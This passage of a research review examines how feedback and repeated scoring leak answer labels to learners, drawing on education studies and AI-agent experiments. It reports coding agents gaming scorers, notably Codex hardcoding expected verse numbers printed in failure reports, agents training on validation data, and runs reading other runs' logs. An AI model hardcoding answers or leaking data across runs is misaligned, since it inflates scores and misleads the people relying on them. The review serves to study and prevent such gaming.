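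The worst case is rare because people who want a good model submit serious attempts, not random answer sheets, and many of these attempts resemble one another. Blum and Hardt add that an analyst who uses the scores only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one is in effect running the Ladder by hand. None of this protects a test set from someone who is trying to extract its labels. An automated agent may also make far more attempts than a person and may do whatever raises its score.

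### Do automated research agents overfit more?

The most direct test so far suggests that repeated scoring doesn't have to cause overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, including image, text and census data. The agents could submit a model for scoring on a validation set but couldn't see its examples, and the researchers measured real progress on a separate holdout set. They found no overfitting with ordinary numerical scores, even in runs of several hundred iterations.

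The researchers then replaced the score with a single bit, which showed only whether the new model beat the best one so far. The agents did as well as before or slightly better on all eight datasets, so they apparently hadn't needed the exact score. On the five classification datasets, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points.

One-bit feedback also makes the possible leak easy to calculate. Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 submissions and 7 improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways, which amounts to 24 bits. With 5,000 independent validation examples, the seventh improvement's measured accuracy is within 4.7 points of its true value, at 95% confidence across all the improvements. This calculation holds only if the organisers fix both limits beforehand and the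 agent gets no information about the validation set except the bits. It fails if the model behind the agent was trained on those examples earlier.

The same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of the 102 points where the score improved, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents had often trained on the validation examples. Some of these tests also used smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of seeing the examples from the effect of the instruction.

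*cua-speedrun* (2026) found overfitting without any such instruction. A coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on only 32. It had data from six models and received a validation error for each method it tried. Across 34 methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error for a seventh, withheld model went from 3.90 to 4.00. The agent had the six models' results as well as the validation scores, so this wasn't a leak through scores alone. Six models are also a very small sample, like the tiny test sets among the Kaggle exceptions.

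*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GEPA, a program that improves an agent's set-up by trial and error. GEPA produced strong gains on the tasks used for tuning but weak or negative ones on new tasks, though this may also be because the new tasks differed in kind. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, attributes part of such gaps to using the same validation set both to guide the search and to choose the winner.

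### What limiting the scores can protect

Limiting the number of scores gives the firmest protection, because it caps the total information a learner can get, whatever it does. For example, a total score on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has 199 possible values and conveys at most 7.6 bits, so a learner that knew none of the answers would need at least 52 scores to recover the whole 396-bit key. Inflating a score takes much less information than recovering the key. On 10,000 yes-or-no labels, a majority vote can gain one percentage point from about 20 random submissions.

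Reporting scores less precisely gives only limited protection. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) proves that feedback of only "better" or "not better" is enough to inflate a score about as fast as the theory allows for such feedback, if the submitted programs can recognise individual test questions. A program that recognises a question can store an answer for it, as a random answer sheet does. In the main experiments of Bertran and colleagues, the agents never saw the validation examples, which made it difficult to write such a program. Hiding the questions as well as the labels may therefore protect a test set better than rounding its scores.

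*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that choosing the best of eight finished training runs by their scores conveys at most three bits about the labels, but notes that even this little information can accompany a large difference in score. In an extreme case, a contaminated learner remembers two versions of an answer key and doesn't know which is correct, so a single comparison of their scores gives it the correct answer to every question.

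Limits on scoring can't protect the labels used for training, because the learner needs a separate reward for each question, usually many times over. They make sense for the held-out set, but work only if the scorer returns only scores. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the failure report also printed the expected answers, and the researchers had to remove them before a held-out test could be meaningful.

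## What happens when feedback names the right answer?

Most teachers tell a pupil more than a score, and so does most test software. The most they can give away is the answer itself. For a learner that has worked out 17 × 24 as 388, the range looks like this:

| Feedback | Example | What the learner still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Wrong" | Find the mistake, correct it and finish the sum |
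| Location of the error | "The mistake is in 17 × 4" | See what went wrong there and finish the sum |
| Hint | "You forgot to carry the 2" | Redo 17 × 4 and finish the sum |
| Stated answer | "Expected 408" | Copy the number |

This order is based on how much work the feedback leaves, but education researchers have more often ordered feedback by complexity, which gives a different result. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2007), a review of more than 100 publications, puts the stated answer near the simple end because it comes with no further information. At the complex end is "informative tutoring", which combines a verdict, marked errors and hints but usually leaves out the answer, so a long reply can reveal less of the label than a short one.

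Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Let Me Teach You*, adapt ideas from education to language models and sort feedback into four types by content. A verdict or a marked error describes the learner's status, a hint gives a procedure, a stated answer or example solution shows the goal, and a clarification of the task gives background. They also list ten features that a trainer can vary, including how detailed the feedback is and how much of it the learner already knew. The list omits whether the learner will still have the information when it uses the skill, which determines whether the information leaks. The scheme is theoretical, and they did not test it on models.

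### An early comparison

In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) compared ten kinds of supervision on the same questions. The learner was a small neural network that read a short story about people moving between rooms and answered questions such as "Where is Mary?" The training data contained answers and a simulated teacher's replies, and Weston set the share of right answers at 50%, 10% or 1%.

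One training method, forward prediction, taught the network to predict the teacher's reply. A network can't predict whether the teacher will accept "bedroom" unless it knows where Mary is, so it learns to answer the questions as a by-product. These were its results on new questions:

| Teacher's reply to a wrong answer | 50% right in training | 10% right | 1% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, that's incorrect" | 93% | 54% | 30% |
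| "No, they are downstairs" | 97% | 99% | 66% |
| "No, the answer is kitchen" | 99% | 96% | 99% |

When half the training answers were right, a verdict was nearly as useful as the stated answer. When almost all were wrong, most verdicts were "no", which conveys very little, and only the stated answer still worked well. On a larger set of questions about films, with 1% of training answers right, the order was the same, with 24% for verdicts, 42% for hints and 58% for stated answers.

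A second method copied only the rewarded answers and ignored the teacher's words. On the film questions at 1%, it scored 26% with verdicts and 27% with stated answers. Extra information in the feedback makes no difference to a learner that can't use it. Likewise, in plain RLVR, a printed label has no effect unless the learner reads it before another attempt.

### What people learn from a stated answer

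Feedback usually helps people learn. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 studies and found an average gain of about half a standard deviation, though results varied widely. Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) note that feedback works much better if it includes the correct response than if it only marks an answer right or wrong. But much of this research tested people on the questions they had already practised.

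Hausman and Rhodes (2018) also tested new questions in *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning Concepts From Reading Texts*. Students answered multiple-choice questions about six short texts before reading them. Some questions were conceptual, meaning no sentence in the text gave the answer. For example, students had to combine separate passages on warming and glaciers to infer that more carbon dioxide leads to higher sea levels. Half the students saw the correct answer for ten seconds after each guess. They did much better when the same questions came up again, but no better on new questions about the same texts.

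Two more groups of about 40 students saw the answers without reading the texts. On conceptual questions, they scored 86% on repeated ones and 37% on new ones, the latter being about what they had scored before any teaching. For factual questions, the figures were 91% and 34%. Hausman and Rhodes conclude that stating the answers had turned conceptual questions into factual ones. A student could now answer the sea-level question by remembering two words. In the last experiment, students learned only whether each guess was right, and their scores on repeated questions still improved. Hausman and Rhodes attribute this to memory too, which is plausible because each question had only four options.

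*Explanation feedback is better than correct answer feedback* (Butler, Godbole and Marsh, 2012) suggests why earlier researchers had seen little benefit in feedback that went beyond the correct answer. Most of their final tests repeated the original questions, so in effect they had no held-out set. Butler, Godbole and Marsh tested people two days later on both repeated and new questions. People who had seen only the correct answers did as well on the repeated questions as those who had also seen explanations, but worse on the new ones. Shute describes a similar result from 1994 with verbal analogies, where correct answers led to better scores than general advice on a memory test but not on a new task.

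In *Beyond right or wrong*, students did better on new problems after feedback about their response or the underlying concept than after being told only "right" or "wrong."

In Hausman and Rhodes's experiments, giving learners the answer after an attempt did not measurably harm their performance on new questions. There is more evidence of harm when learners can get the answer before they try. Shute reports that a 1991 analysis of 40 studies found that feedback helped less when learners could look up the answer first.

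A more recent experiment involved nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students in Turkey. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes three groups: one practised with a chatbot called GPT Base, another with GPT Tutor, which gave hints and drew on teachers' input, and a third with ordinary materials. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that practice performance improved by 48% with GPT Base and 127% with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the chatbots away, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than students who had never had one. The GPT Tutor group largely avoided this loss.

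The students' practice scores had gone up while their own skill fell behind, as we would expect from label leakage. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of giving students the right answers. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most users of GPT Base just asked for the answer, and the answer was right only 51% of the time. Some of the loss may have come from copying wrong answers.

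Guessing first seems to help even when the only aim is to remember the answer. In *The Pretesting Effect*, Mera, Dianova and Marin-Garcia (2025) found that people who guessed an answer before seeing it recalled it better than people who only read it.

### Two coding agents and a printed answer

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, a July 2026 paper by Askarbekuly and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on AI agents. It describes what happened when a failure report accidentally included the correct answers. The researchers run an app that checks people's memorised recitation of the Quran. The app's first step takes a speech-recognition transcript, identifies the verses and divides the words between them, or rejects the recording if it isn't Quran recitation. The researchers asked two coding agents to write a program for this step, using 258 recordings from real users, only four of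 which were not recitation.

The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour. In each experiment, the agent changed its program, ran a scorer it could not edit, and kept the change only if the score improved. The score adds up the errors in identifying verses, dividing the words and rejecting other recordings, so lower is better. An empty program scores 2.0. There was no held-out set. When a program got a recording wrong, the failure report printed the expected verse numbers.

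| Run | Final score | Experiments | Hardcoded verse numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.0875 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0852 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude 3 | 0.0621 | 13 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0061 | 30 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0101 | 16 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0050 | 22 | 41 |

A hardcoded verse number is one that the agent wrote directly into the program. Verse numbers in these data have six digits, so the researchers could count them automatically. The count can include legitimate constants, such as the number of a chapter's first verse, but the programs also contained clear cases of memorisation. One of Codex's programs checked for a particular garbled transcript and returned its verse. Another combined two verses when certain words were missing, a rule that fitted a single recording.

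On average, Codex's scores were about eleven times better than Claude's. Two of its programs beat the 0.008 that the correct labels would have scored, which was possible because two of the labels were inconsistent. Yet all six runs arrived at the same general method, which standardises the spelling, finds the chapter from short sequences of matching words, and then aligns the transcript with the text. After 13 experiments, Codex scored 0.026 to 0.044, about twice as good as Claude. It gained the rest of its lead later by writing special cases for its remaining failures. Claude stopped before that stage, described its remaining failures as unwinnable and refused to write exceptions for single recordings, although the instructions did not forbid them.

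### The second study

The researchers then split the recordings into 151 for training and 107 held out, and removed the expected verses from the failure report. They told both agents about the split and warned them that memorising would not carry over to the held-out recordings. They also isolated each run from the others. The researchers themselves scored the finished programs on the held-out recordings.

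| Run | Training score | Held-out score | Held-out score without the rejection part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.0441 | 0.0796 | 0.0796 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0982 | 0.1534 | 0.1534 |
| Claude 3 | 0.0661 | 0.1306 | 0.1306 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0869 | 0.0869 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0451 | 0.5882 | 0.0882 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | 0.0793 |

None of the programs contained a hardcoded verse number. Codex still scored more than three times better than Claude on the training recordings, but it did worse on the full held-out score, at 0.251 against Claude's 0.121. The whole difference comes from one of Codex's programs failing to reject a recording that was not recitation. The held-out set contained only two such recordings, so each mistake added 0.5 to a program's score. Without the part of the score for these recordings, Codex averaged 0.085 and Claude 0.121, and Codex's runs were also more consistent.

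This surprised the researchers. One of their predictions before the second study was that Codex's scores would worsen much more than Claude's between training and held-out recordings. They report that this prediction was confirmed, with average gaps of 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude. But the same unrejected recording accounts for most of Codex's gap. Without it, the gaps are about 0.065 and 0.052, which is little difference with three runs each.

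A collaborator later ran two other coding tools, Cursor and Antigravity, under the new rules but with less control over the models and hardware. They produced no hardcoded answers either, and scored 0.273 and 0.125 without the rejection part. Among the four tools, those that ran more experiments tended to do better on the held-out recordings.

The best program has replaced the app's hand-built one. It scored 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the old program (lower is better). Without its failure to reject one recording, the old program would have scored roughly 0.26. The researchers chose the best program by its held-out score, so 0.079 probably slightly overstates how well it performs.

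### Three incidents and five rules

Besides the leak through the printed verse numbers, information leaked from one run to another. In an early attempt at the second study, a Codex run used the project's shared git storage to read logs from the first study and a program that a Claude run was still writing. On two occasions, Claude runs saved advice for "future runs on this repo" in the tool's long-term memory. That advice never reached a later run because the researchers always used new folder names. They discarded the contaminated attempts and gave every new run a fresh copy of the project with no history.

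Both agents had also read the expected verses in the first study, but Claude didn't hardcode them. The agents made better use of labels in one case, when both flagged the same training label as probably wrong and declined to fit it. A human check confirmed the error.

Askarbekuly and colleagues draw five rules from all this for anyone who leaves an agent to work against a score:

1. Keep some data out of the agent's reach, score the finished program on it, and report the gap.
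2. Let failure reports repeat inputs and the program's own outputs, but never the labels.
3. Isolate runs by how the system is built, without relying on instructions.
4. Check the agent's own tools, such as long-term memory, for ways to carry information between runs.
5. Report each part of a score separately, and write down predictions beforehand.

The rule about labels follows most directly from the hardcoding, though the two studies can't show how much it achieves without the others.

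### What the two studies leave open

Because four things changed at once, it is unclear which of them stopped the hardcoding. The paper's conclusion attributes the change to "one paragraph of disclosure", but its more careful analysis attributes it to the whole package. The warning may well have helped, as a stricter prompt did in Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests. But withholding the expected verses would have made hardcoding harder for Codex whatever the instructions said. Separate experiments, one changing only the warning and the other only the failure report, would settle this. *BAITBENCH* (2026) comes closer to the first experiment. Its agents work in a similar loop and can access the target values, and each task runs under two prompts, one of which asks only for a good score and doesn't mention validity.

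Each agent also had only three runs. If the agents were equally good, all three Codex runs would still beat all three Claude runs one time in 20. The count of hardcoded verses is stronger evidence than the scores, but it describes two products on one task. It doesn't establish a lasting difference between the companies, as OpenAI's newest models cheated less often than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's tests.

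The researchers describe Codex's extra effort on the training recordings as wasted but harmless. That fits the second study, where Codex's heavily tuned programs still did well on held-out recordings. But those programs contained no memorised answers. The programs that did came from the first study, which had no unused recordings to test them on. Memorising was probably harmless there too, because an exception for one garbled transcript doesn't change the rest of the program.

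It can be harmful elsewhere. *SpecBench* (2026) includes a program that used a lookup table instead of a general method and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones. A large gap between visible and held-out scores can also occur without memorised answers. Another program in SpecBench passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because it handled each database command separately and failed when a query combined them.

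The agents in these experiments rewrote a program while their own parameters stayed the same, so the results also don't show what a model would learn if trainers rewarded it for hardcoding.

### The case against stating the answer

The argument for keeping labels out of feedback goes as follows:

1. The scorer rewards any output that matches the label, however the learner produced it.
2. A learner that has seen the label can produce a match by storing it.
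3. On a question that its current method gets wrong, storing one answer is usually easier than improving the method.
4. Training keeps whatever raises the reward, so it keeps the stored answers.
5. The score rises, but a user with a new question gets no benefit.

The argument fits Codex's first three runs well. Codex began with a general method and turned to special cases when further improvement became hard. Claude's runs show that the argument is about an incentive, which a learner may not follow.

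The argument also assumes that the same questions come back, since a stored answer earns nothing if its question never returns. And it shows only that the score becomes misleading. Concluding that skill suffers too requires a reason why storing answers gets in the way of learning. People may stop practising, as the Turkish students seem to have done. Similarly, once a model trained with GRPO can recall 408 every time, its attempts at 17 × 24 no longer differ in reward, so it learns nothing more about multiplication from that question.

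Withholding the right answer can also reduce how much a network learns. When almost all the training answers in Weston's experiment were wrong, the network learned far less from being told whether an answer was right than from being told the right answer.

### When stating the answer is sound

Sometimes it is right to memorise the answer. A pupil should memorise that 7 × 4 is 28, because working out 17 × 24 depends on it, and so do other multiplications. Codex's programs similarly included a table of the 14 fixed combinations of letters that open some chapters of the Quran. The researchers regard this table as legitimate because no new combinations will turn up.

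Stated answers can also teach a general rule if the examples vary enough. In Weston's stories Mary keeps moving, so a network that memorised "kitchen" would soon be wrong, and only following the story keeps working. People can learn concepts from stated answers too. In an experiment from *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation*, some students saw descriptions of hypothetical experiments with the correct classification attached, while others had to classify them first. Both groups did equally well on new cases, although explanations again helped more than bare answers.

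Trainers can also remove the help during training, so that the learner has to manage without it. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) describes a navigation task in which agents learned by following an expert. Agents that only copied the expert did well until it left, and then failed. The researchers got a better result by removing the expert partway through training and changing the surroundings at random, so that memorising a path didn't help. They also gave the agent a memory and a tendency to attend to the expert, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the first two changes.

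How varied the training examples need to be depends on how much the learner can memorize. Most pupils couldn't memorize the answers to a thousand multiplication problems, but a large language model could, especially if it sees each one a dozen times. Trainers can safely show the answer after each problem if they can keep generating new ones, but if they reuse the same few hundred recordings in every experiment, they need feedback that helps without containing the label.

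## How can feedback help without giving the answer away?

Trainers who reuse the same questions have four main ways to limit what a comment reveals. They can keep the answer key from whoever writes the comment, mask the answer in the finished text, replace comments on single questions with one that covers many, or give hints in stages. For the learner that answered 388 to 17 × 24, they look like this:

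| Technique | Example | How the label can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the key | A writer who sees only the question and the working comments, "7 × 4 is 28, and you didn't carry the 2" | The writer works out 408 and mentions it |
| Masking | "17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 340 + 68 = [hidden]" | The learner does the last sum |
| Generalising | After similar mistakes in 17 × 24, 38 × 6 and 56 × 3: "When two digits multiply to 10 or more, carry the tens" | Details of single questions stay in the comment |
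| Graded hints | "Check the carrying", then "Look at 7 × 4", then "Carry the 2" | The later hints do most of the work |

### Withholding the key from the writer

A model that writes feedback without seeing the answer key can't copy from it. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) withholds the key by default because small models tend to leak a solution when they have one. The study tested 13 open-weight models, each as both student and teacher. The student had up to ten attempts at a problem, and after each failure the teacher explained the most important mistake. The problems were olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), language puzzles (Linguini) and puzzles about transforming coloured grids (ARC-AGI1).

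They also checked the comments on mathematics and the language puzzles for leaks, using the same student model throughout. A separate model read the solution, the student's answer and the teacher's comment, and judged whether the comment revealed information that made the problem trivial. It found leaks in at most 5% of comments. Teachers without the key leaked less than teachers with it, and the difference was mostly among the smaller models.

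A 5% leak rate per comment can mean a much higher rate per problem. A student that keeps failing gets nine comments, and if each had an independent 5% chance of leaking the answer, 37% of such students would get at least one leak.

The audit also didn't cover the grid puzzles, where it is harder to tell whether a comment gives the answer away. In one of the dialogues that Cupiał and colleagues published, the student had to work out how copies of a shape form a cross. The teacher listed the correct rotation for each arm, and the student then produced the right grid. The comment never showed the finished grid, but it contained the whole rule, which was the answer if the skill is discovering rules.

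Withholding the answer from the teacher makes some of its comments less useful. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, giving the teacher the answer raised the share of language puzzles solved within ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%, and the share of grid puzzles from 36.2% to 40.8%. In mathematics, average accuracy over the ten attempts rose from 42.8% to 47.5%, and giving the teacher the full solution worked no better than giving it only the final answer. In programming, the reference solution added less than one percentage point, probably because the teacher already had the test results for the student's code.

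Part of the large gain on the language puzzles may come from leaked answers rather than better teaching, since even a low leak rate could add up over as many as nine comments per problem. A teacher without the answer key may also still have information about the label. On the grid puzzles, for example, teachers received a report on how the student's grid differed from the hidden target.

### Masking, and what filters miss

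Masking works best on automatic reports, where the label is in a known place. The recitation-software reports, for example, could leave out the expected verses. In free text, a program has to find the label first, and the rest of the comment may still reveal it, as in "340 + 68 = [hidden]".

A filter rejects a leaking comment instead of editing it. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) presents AGOPS, a system that produces guidelines for writing better requests to language models. To test a guideline, one model reads an incomplete question and its reference answer, then writes a complete version of the question for a second model to solve. The score depends on whether the second model succeeds. The first model can raise the score by including the answer in the question, so AGOPS needed a filter.

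The filter measures how much of the reference answer the new text copies:

overlap = (six-character strings of the answer that appear in the new text but not in the original question) / (six-character strings of the answer that don't appear in the original question)

Applied to comments on 17 × 24, with "68 + 340 = 408" as the stored solution, it gives these results:

| Comment | Overlap | What the learner still has to do |
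|---|---|---|
| "68 + 340 = 408" | 100% | Copy the number |
| "Now add 68 + 340" | 33% | One addition |
| "You are 20 too low" | 0% | Add 20 to 388 |
| "The answer is half of 816" | 0% | One division |
| "Check the carrying" | 0% | Find the mistake and redo the sum |

The last three comments get the same score, though two of them nearly state the label. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their filter misses rephrased answers and texts that narrow down the possibilities. It also misses a bare conclusion, because one number is a tiny part of a long solution. To catch bare conclusions, they added a list of giveaway phrases such as "the correct answer is".

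AGOPS applies a cut-off to this overlap rather than a penalty that grows with the amount copied. The writer gets up to eight tries to stay below a limit of 25% to 45%, depending on the task. If all eight fail, the solver gets the original, incomplete question. Richter and colleagues set each limit to reject almost none of the complete questions supplied with the benchmarks. Before any optimisation, the filter rejected 3.1% to 10.0% of the writer's texts, or up to 18.0% with the giveaway phrases.

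Without the filter, the guidelines increasingly encouraged copying. One guideline for programming tasks was to specify details such as starting values, loop limits and comparison operators, which amounts to dictating the program. The filter reduced word-for-word copying, but a published guideline produced with it still calls for "the exact algorithm/logic embodied by the reference answer". A writer can describe that logic in plain English with little character overlap with the reference answer.

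GPT-4.1-mini solved 87.6% of these programming tasks with AGOPS guidelines and 77.0% with the benchmark's own complete descriptions. Richter and colleagues attribute the difference to gaps in those descriptions. For example, one reference program returns a special value for an empty string, which no solver could have guessed. Their explanation is reasonable, but the score would also rise if the guidelines described the algorithm.

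Richter and colleagues also ran a more thorough test, in which a model tried to reconstruct the reference answer from the new question. In mathematics and medicine, the model recovered about as much of the answer as it did from the benchmarks' complete questions, but in programming it recovered more. This kind of test can catch paraphrases that a character count misses, but they considered it too resource-intensive to run on every text during optimisation.

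### One comment for many questions

A comment that has to fit several questions has little use for the label of any one of them. Chu, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGrad*, use this idea to improve the written instructions, or prompts, of several language models that work as a team. When the team fails a question, the method works as follows:

1. Give one model a hint based on the correct answer or on the conditions an answer must meet, and see whether the team now succeeds. If not, try another model.
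2. Keep the hinted model's new output as a "pseudo-label", an example of what it should have produced.
3. Have another model compare the failed output with the pseudo-label and comment on how the prompt should change.
4. Group similar comments from different questions and write one general comment for each group.
5. Rewrite the prompt accordingly, and keep the new version only if it does better on the group's questions and on a separate validation set.

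In one example, one output exposed an organisation's name and another exposed a location. The corrected outputs used placeholders instead. The general comment became a rule about removing identifying details, which could be stated without naming the organisation or the location.

Chu and colleagues had a language model check each stage for content from the correct answers, across five benchmarks:

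| Stage | Texts with answer content |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | 218 of 973 (22.4%) |
| Comments on single questions | 112 of 973 (11.5%) |
| Generalised comments | 0 of 312 |

Writing a comment roughly halved the leakage, and generalising the comment removed all the leakage that the judge could detect. The true rate may not be zero, because the judge may have missed paraphrases and the sample was limited. If 1% of generalised comments leaked, a sample of 312 would still contain no leaks about 4% of the time.

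Even so, 3 of the 48 final prompts contained material specific to single questions. Chu and colleagues say the likely source is the few example questions that the model sees when it rewrites the prompts. Cleaning the comments doesn't prevent this kind of leak if the rewriting model can also read the raw cases.

Such material isn't always a label. One of their optimised prompts mentions the politician Dan Boren and the population of Madeira, but has "<date>" and "<number>" in place of the facts. A learner couldn't copy an answer from that, although the prompt clearly retains traces of particular questions.

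Generalising didn't make the feedback less effective. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, grouped comments led to 73.9% accuracy when generalised and 72.7% when only joined together. On a privacy task, the scores were 95.2% and 92.4%. With three runs each, the HotpotQA difference is within the noise.

In the intermediate results, 87% of the prompt changes proposed without generalisation helped on the questions that led to them. With generalisation, 72% did, but those that did were more likely to help on the validation questions too. We would expect this if comments on single questions work partly by fixing only those questions.

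The technique needs several failures with a common cause. A general rule can't teach a learner an isolated fact, such as the capital of Mongolia. Chu and colleagues had about three comments that applied to only one question for every general comment.

### Graded hints

A teacher can start with the least revealing hint and say more only if the learner fails again. With hints, GRPO can also reward some attempts on questions where every attempt would otherwise fail.

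But the learner will later have to solve problems without the hint. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, contrast two hints for a quadratic equation. One suggests factoring the left-hand side, a strategy the learner might have found by itself. The other gives the factors, so the learner never practises the critical step. Both can lead to correct answers, and the reward alone doesn't distinguish them.

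Their measure of the difference is called hint reliance. For a correct attempt written with the hint, it compares how probable that same text would be with and without the hint:

reliance = ln(probability with the hint) − ln(probability without the hint)

A reliance of 0 means the hint didn't change how likely the attempt was, and a reliance of 1 means the hint made it about 2.7 times as likely. When the learner writes "7 × 4 = 28, carry the 2" after the hint "Check the carrying", reliance is low if it often writes that line without the hint. An attempt that begins "As the hint says, 17 × 4 = 68" would have high reliance, because the learner would hardly ever write that without the hint.

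### The hint-reliance bound

Xia and colleagues prove that low reliance guarantees some success without the hint. Call the learner's chance of success p with no hint and p_h with one. The proof is short:

1. The probability of one particular correct attempt with the hint is p_h times its share of all correct attempts made with the hint. Without the hint, it is p times its share of all correct attempts made without one.
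2. The reliance of that attempt is therefore ln(p_h / p) + ln(share with the hint / share without).
3. Averaged over the correct attempts made with the hint, the second term becomes a Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative.
4. So the average reliance is at least ln(p_h / p), which rearranges to p ≥ p_h × e^(−reliance).

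If a learner succeeds 60% of the time with a hint, it is guaranteed to succeed at least 22% of the time without it when its reliance is 1, but only at least 3% of the time when its reliance is 3.

The true figure can be much higher than this minimum, because a hint can produce high reliance just by leading the learner to a different method. For example, a learner without a hint might solve 17 × 24 by column multiplication 30% of the time and by splitting 24 into 20 and 4 another 3% of the time. With a hint to split the number, it succeeds 60% of the time, always by splitting. If each method can be written out in only one way, reliance is ln(60/3), or about 3. The bound then guarantees only 3% success without the hint, although the learner actually succeeds 33% of the time.

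The same inequality limits hints. A hint that raises success from 1% to 60% must have a reliance of at least ln 60, or about 4.1. If the learner can almost never solve a question, a very effective hint for it cannot have low reliance.

For long answers, the guarantee has little practical value. Reliance adds up over all the tokens of an attempt, so an average of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over 1,000 tokens, and the guaranteed success rate falls from 60% to about 0.003%. In training, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the attempt, so they use a different quantity from the one in the theorem. The theorem also describes only the learner as it is now, so experiments are needed to find out whether practising with low-reliance hints makes it better at working alone.

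### Do less revealing hints teach more?

Xia and colleagues' system, HiLL, trains two models together, a learner and a hinter. When the learner fails a question eight times, the hinter sees the question, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The learner then makes eight new attempts with each hint. The hinter's reward is the chance that a group of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures, multiplied by a number that gets smaller as the learner relies more on the hint. Hints that state the answer or key intermediate results earn a penalty.

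For example, a hint that leads to four correct attempts out of eight scores 0.99 on the first part, and one that leads to only one scores 0.66. But if the first hint has a reliance of 0.15 per token and the second has none, their rewards are 0.60 and 0.66, so the less effective hint scores higher.

Xia and colleagues also trained a version of HiLL without the reliance term, which allows a fairly direct comparison between less and more revealing hints. That version's hints were longer and contained more mathematics. On one geometry problem, HiLL's 18-word hint was to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it, while the other version's hint set up the coordinates and equations in 108 words. The learner solved the problem 38% of the time with the longer hint and 13% of the time with the shorter one.

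After training, however, the learners that had received the less revealing hints did better without any hints. These are average scores on the mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Hints, reliance ignored | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| Hints, low reliance rewarded | 24.6% | 44.2% |

The order was the same for the average score on two benchmarks outside mathematics. But the differences are small, and the results may be somewhat too high because Xia and colleagues chose the best version of each learner by its benchmark accuracy. Each training step also took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as in plain GRPO.

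In another direct comparison, *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025), which presents a method called NuRL, similarly found that abstract, high-level hints worked best.

The wording that introduces a hint can also affect the learner's answers. Xia and colleagues avoided phrases like "Here is a hint to help you" because they led the learner to write "Given the hint" in its answers. Similarly, a model trained by self-distillation can refer to a solution it was never shown.

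Rules against leaking don't always keep the answer out of hints either. One of HiLL's published hints, about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, described the result as "just above 25", when the correct answer is exactly 25. Even with this hint, only about one attempt in eight succeeded.

### How much of a solution to show

Some trainers use the opening of a worked solution as the hint, and can then vary how much they show. A solution to 17 × 24 might have five lines:

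1. Split 24 into 20 and 4.
2. 17 × 4 = 68.
3. 17 × 20 = 340.
4. 68 + 340 = 408.
5. The answer is 408.

The first 20% suggests a method, 60% leaves one addition, and 80% includes the label.

In *ADHint*, by Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), the learner first tries each question without a hint, and the more often it fails, the more of the solution it then sees. With a maximum of 20%, a learner that failed every attempt would see about 20% of the solution, and one that failed half would see about 10%. For models that handle both images and text, this maximum worked better than higher or lower ones. It kept the average reward for hinted attempts between 0.5 and 0.7, so most groups of attempts would have contained both successes and failures.

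The 20% figure isn't a general rule; the same researchers set the maximum at 40% for text-only mathematics. The amount of text a percentage represents also depends on the length of the solutions. Theirs averaged 3,100 tokens, so 20% was about 620 tokens, more than twice the length of a typical complete solution in some earlier datasets.

Showing a model too much of the solution can be worse than showing it none. On a 7-billion-parameter model, ADHint averaged 58.6% across six benchmarks, and GRPO without hints averaged 56.5%. Two earlier methods that show more of the solution averaged 51.8% and 43.7%, although Zhang and colleagues report that such methods can push the training reward above 0.9. A high training reward with a low score on unaided questions is the usual sign of leakage. Zhang and colleagues reran the earlier methods themselves on harder data, and some of the competing runs crashed.

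In one version of ADHint, hinted and unhinted attempts competed in the same GRPO group. During training, the reward for hinted attempts kept rising while the reward for unhinted ones collapsed. Hinted attempts succeed more often, so they supply most of the examples that GRPO reinforces, and the learner gets better at finishing solutions that others started. But what appears to be the same change lowered the benchmark score by only about one point, so the loss of unaided skill may have been less severe than the training curves suggest.

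### Learners don't use all the help they get

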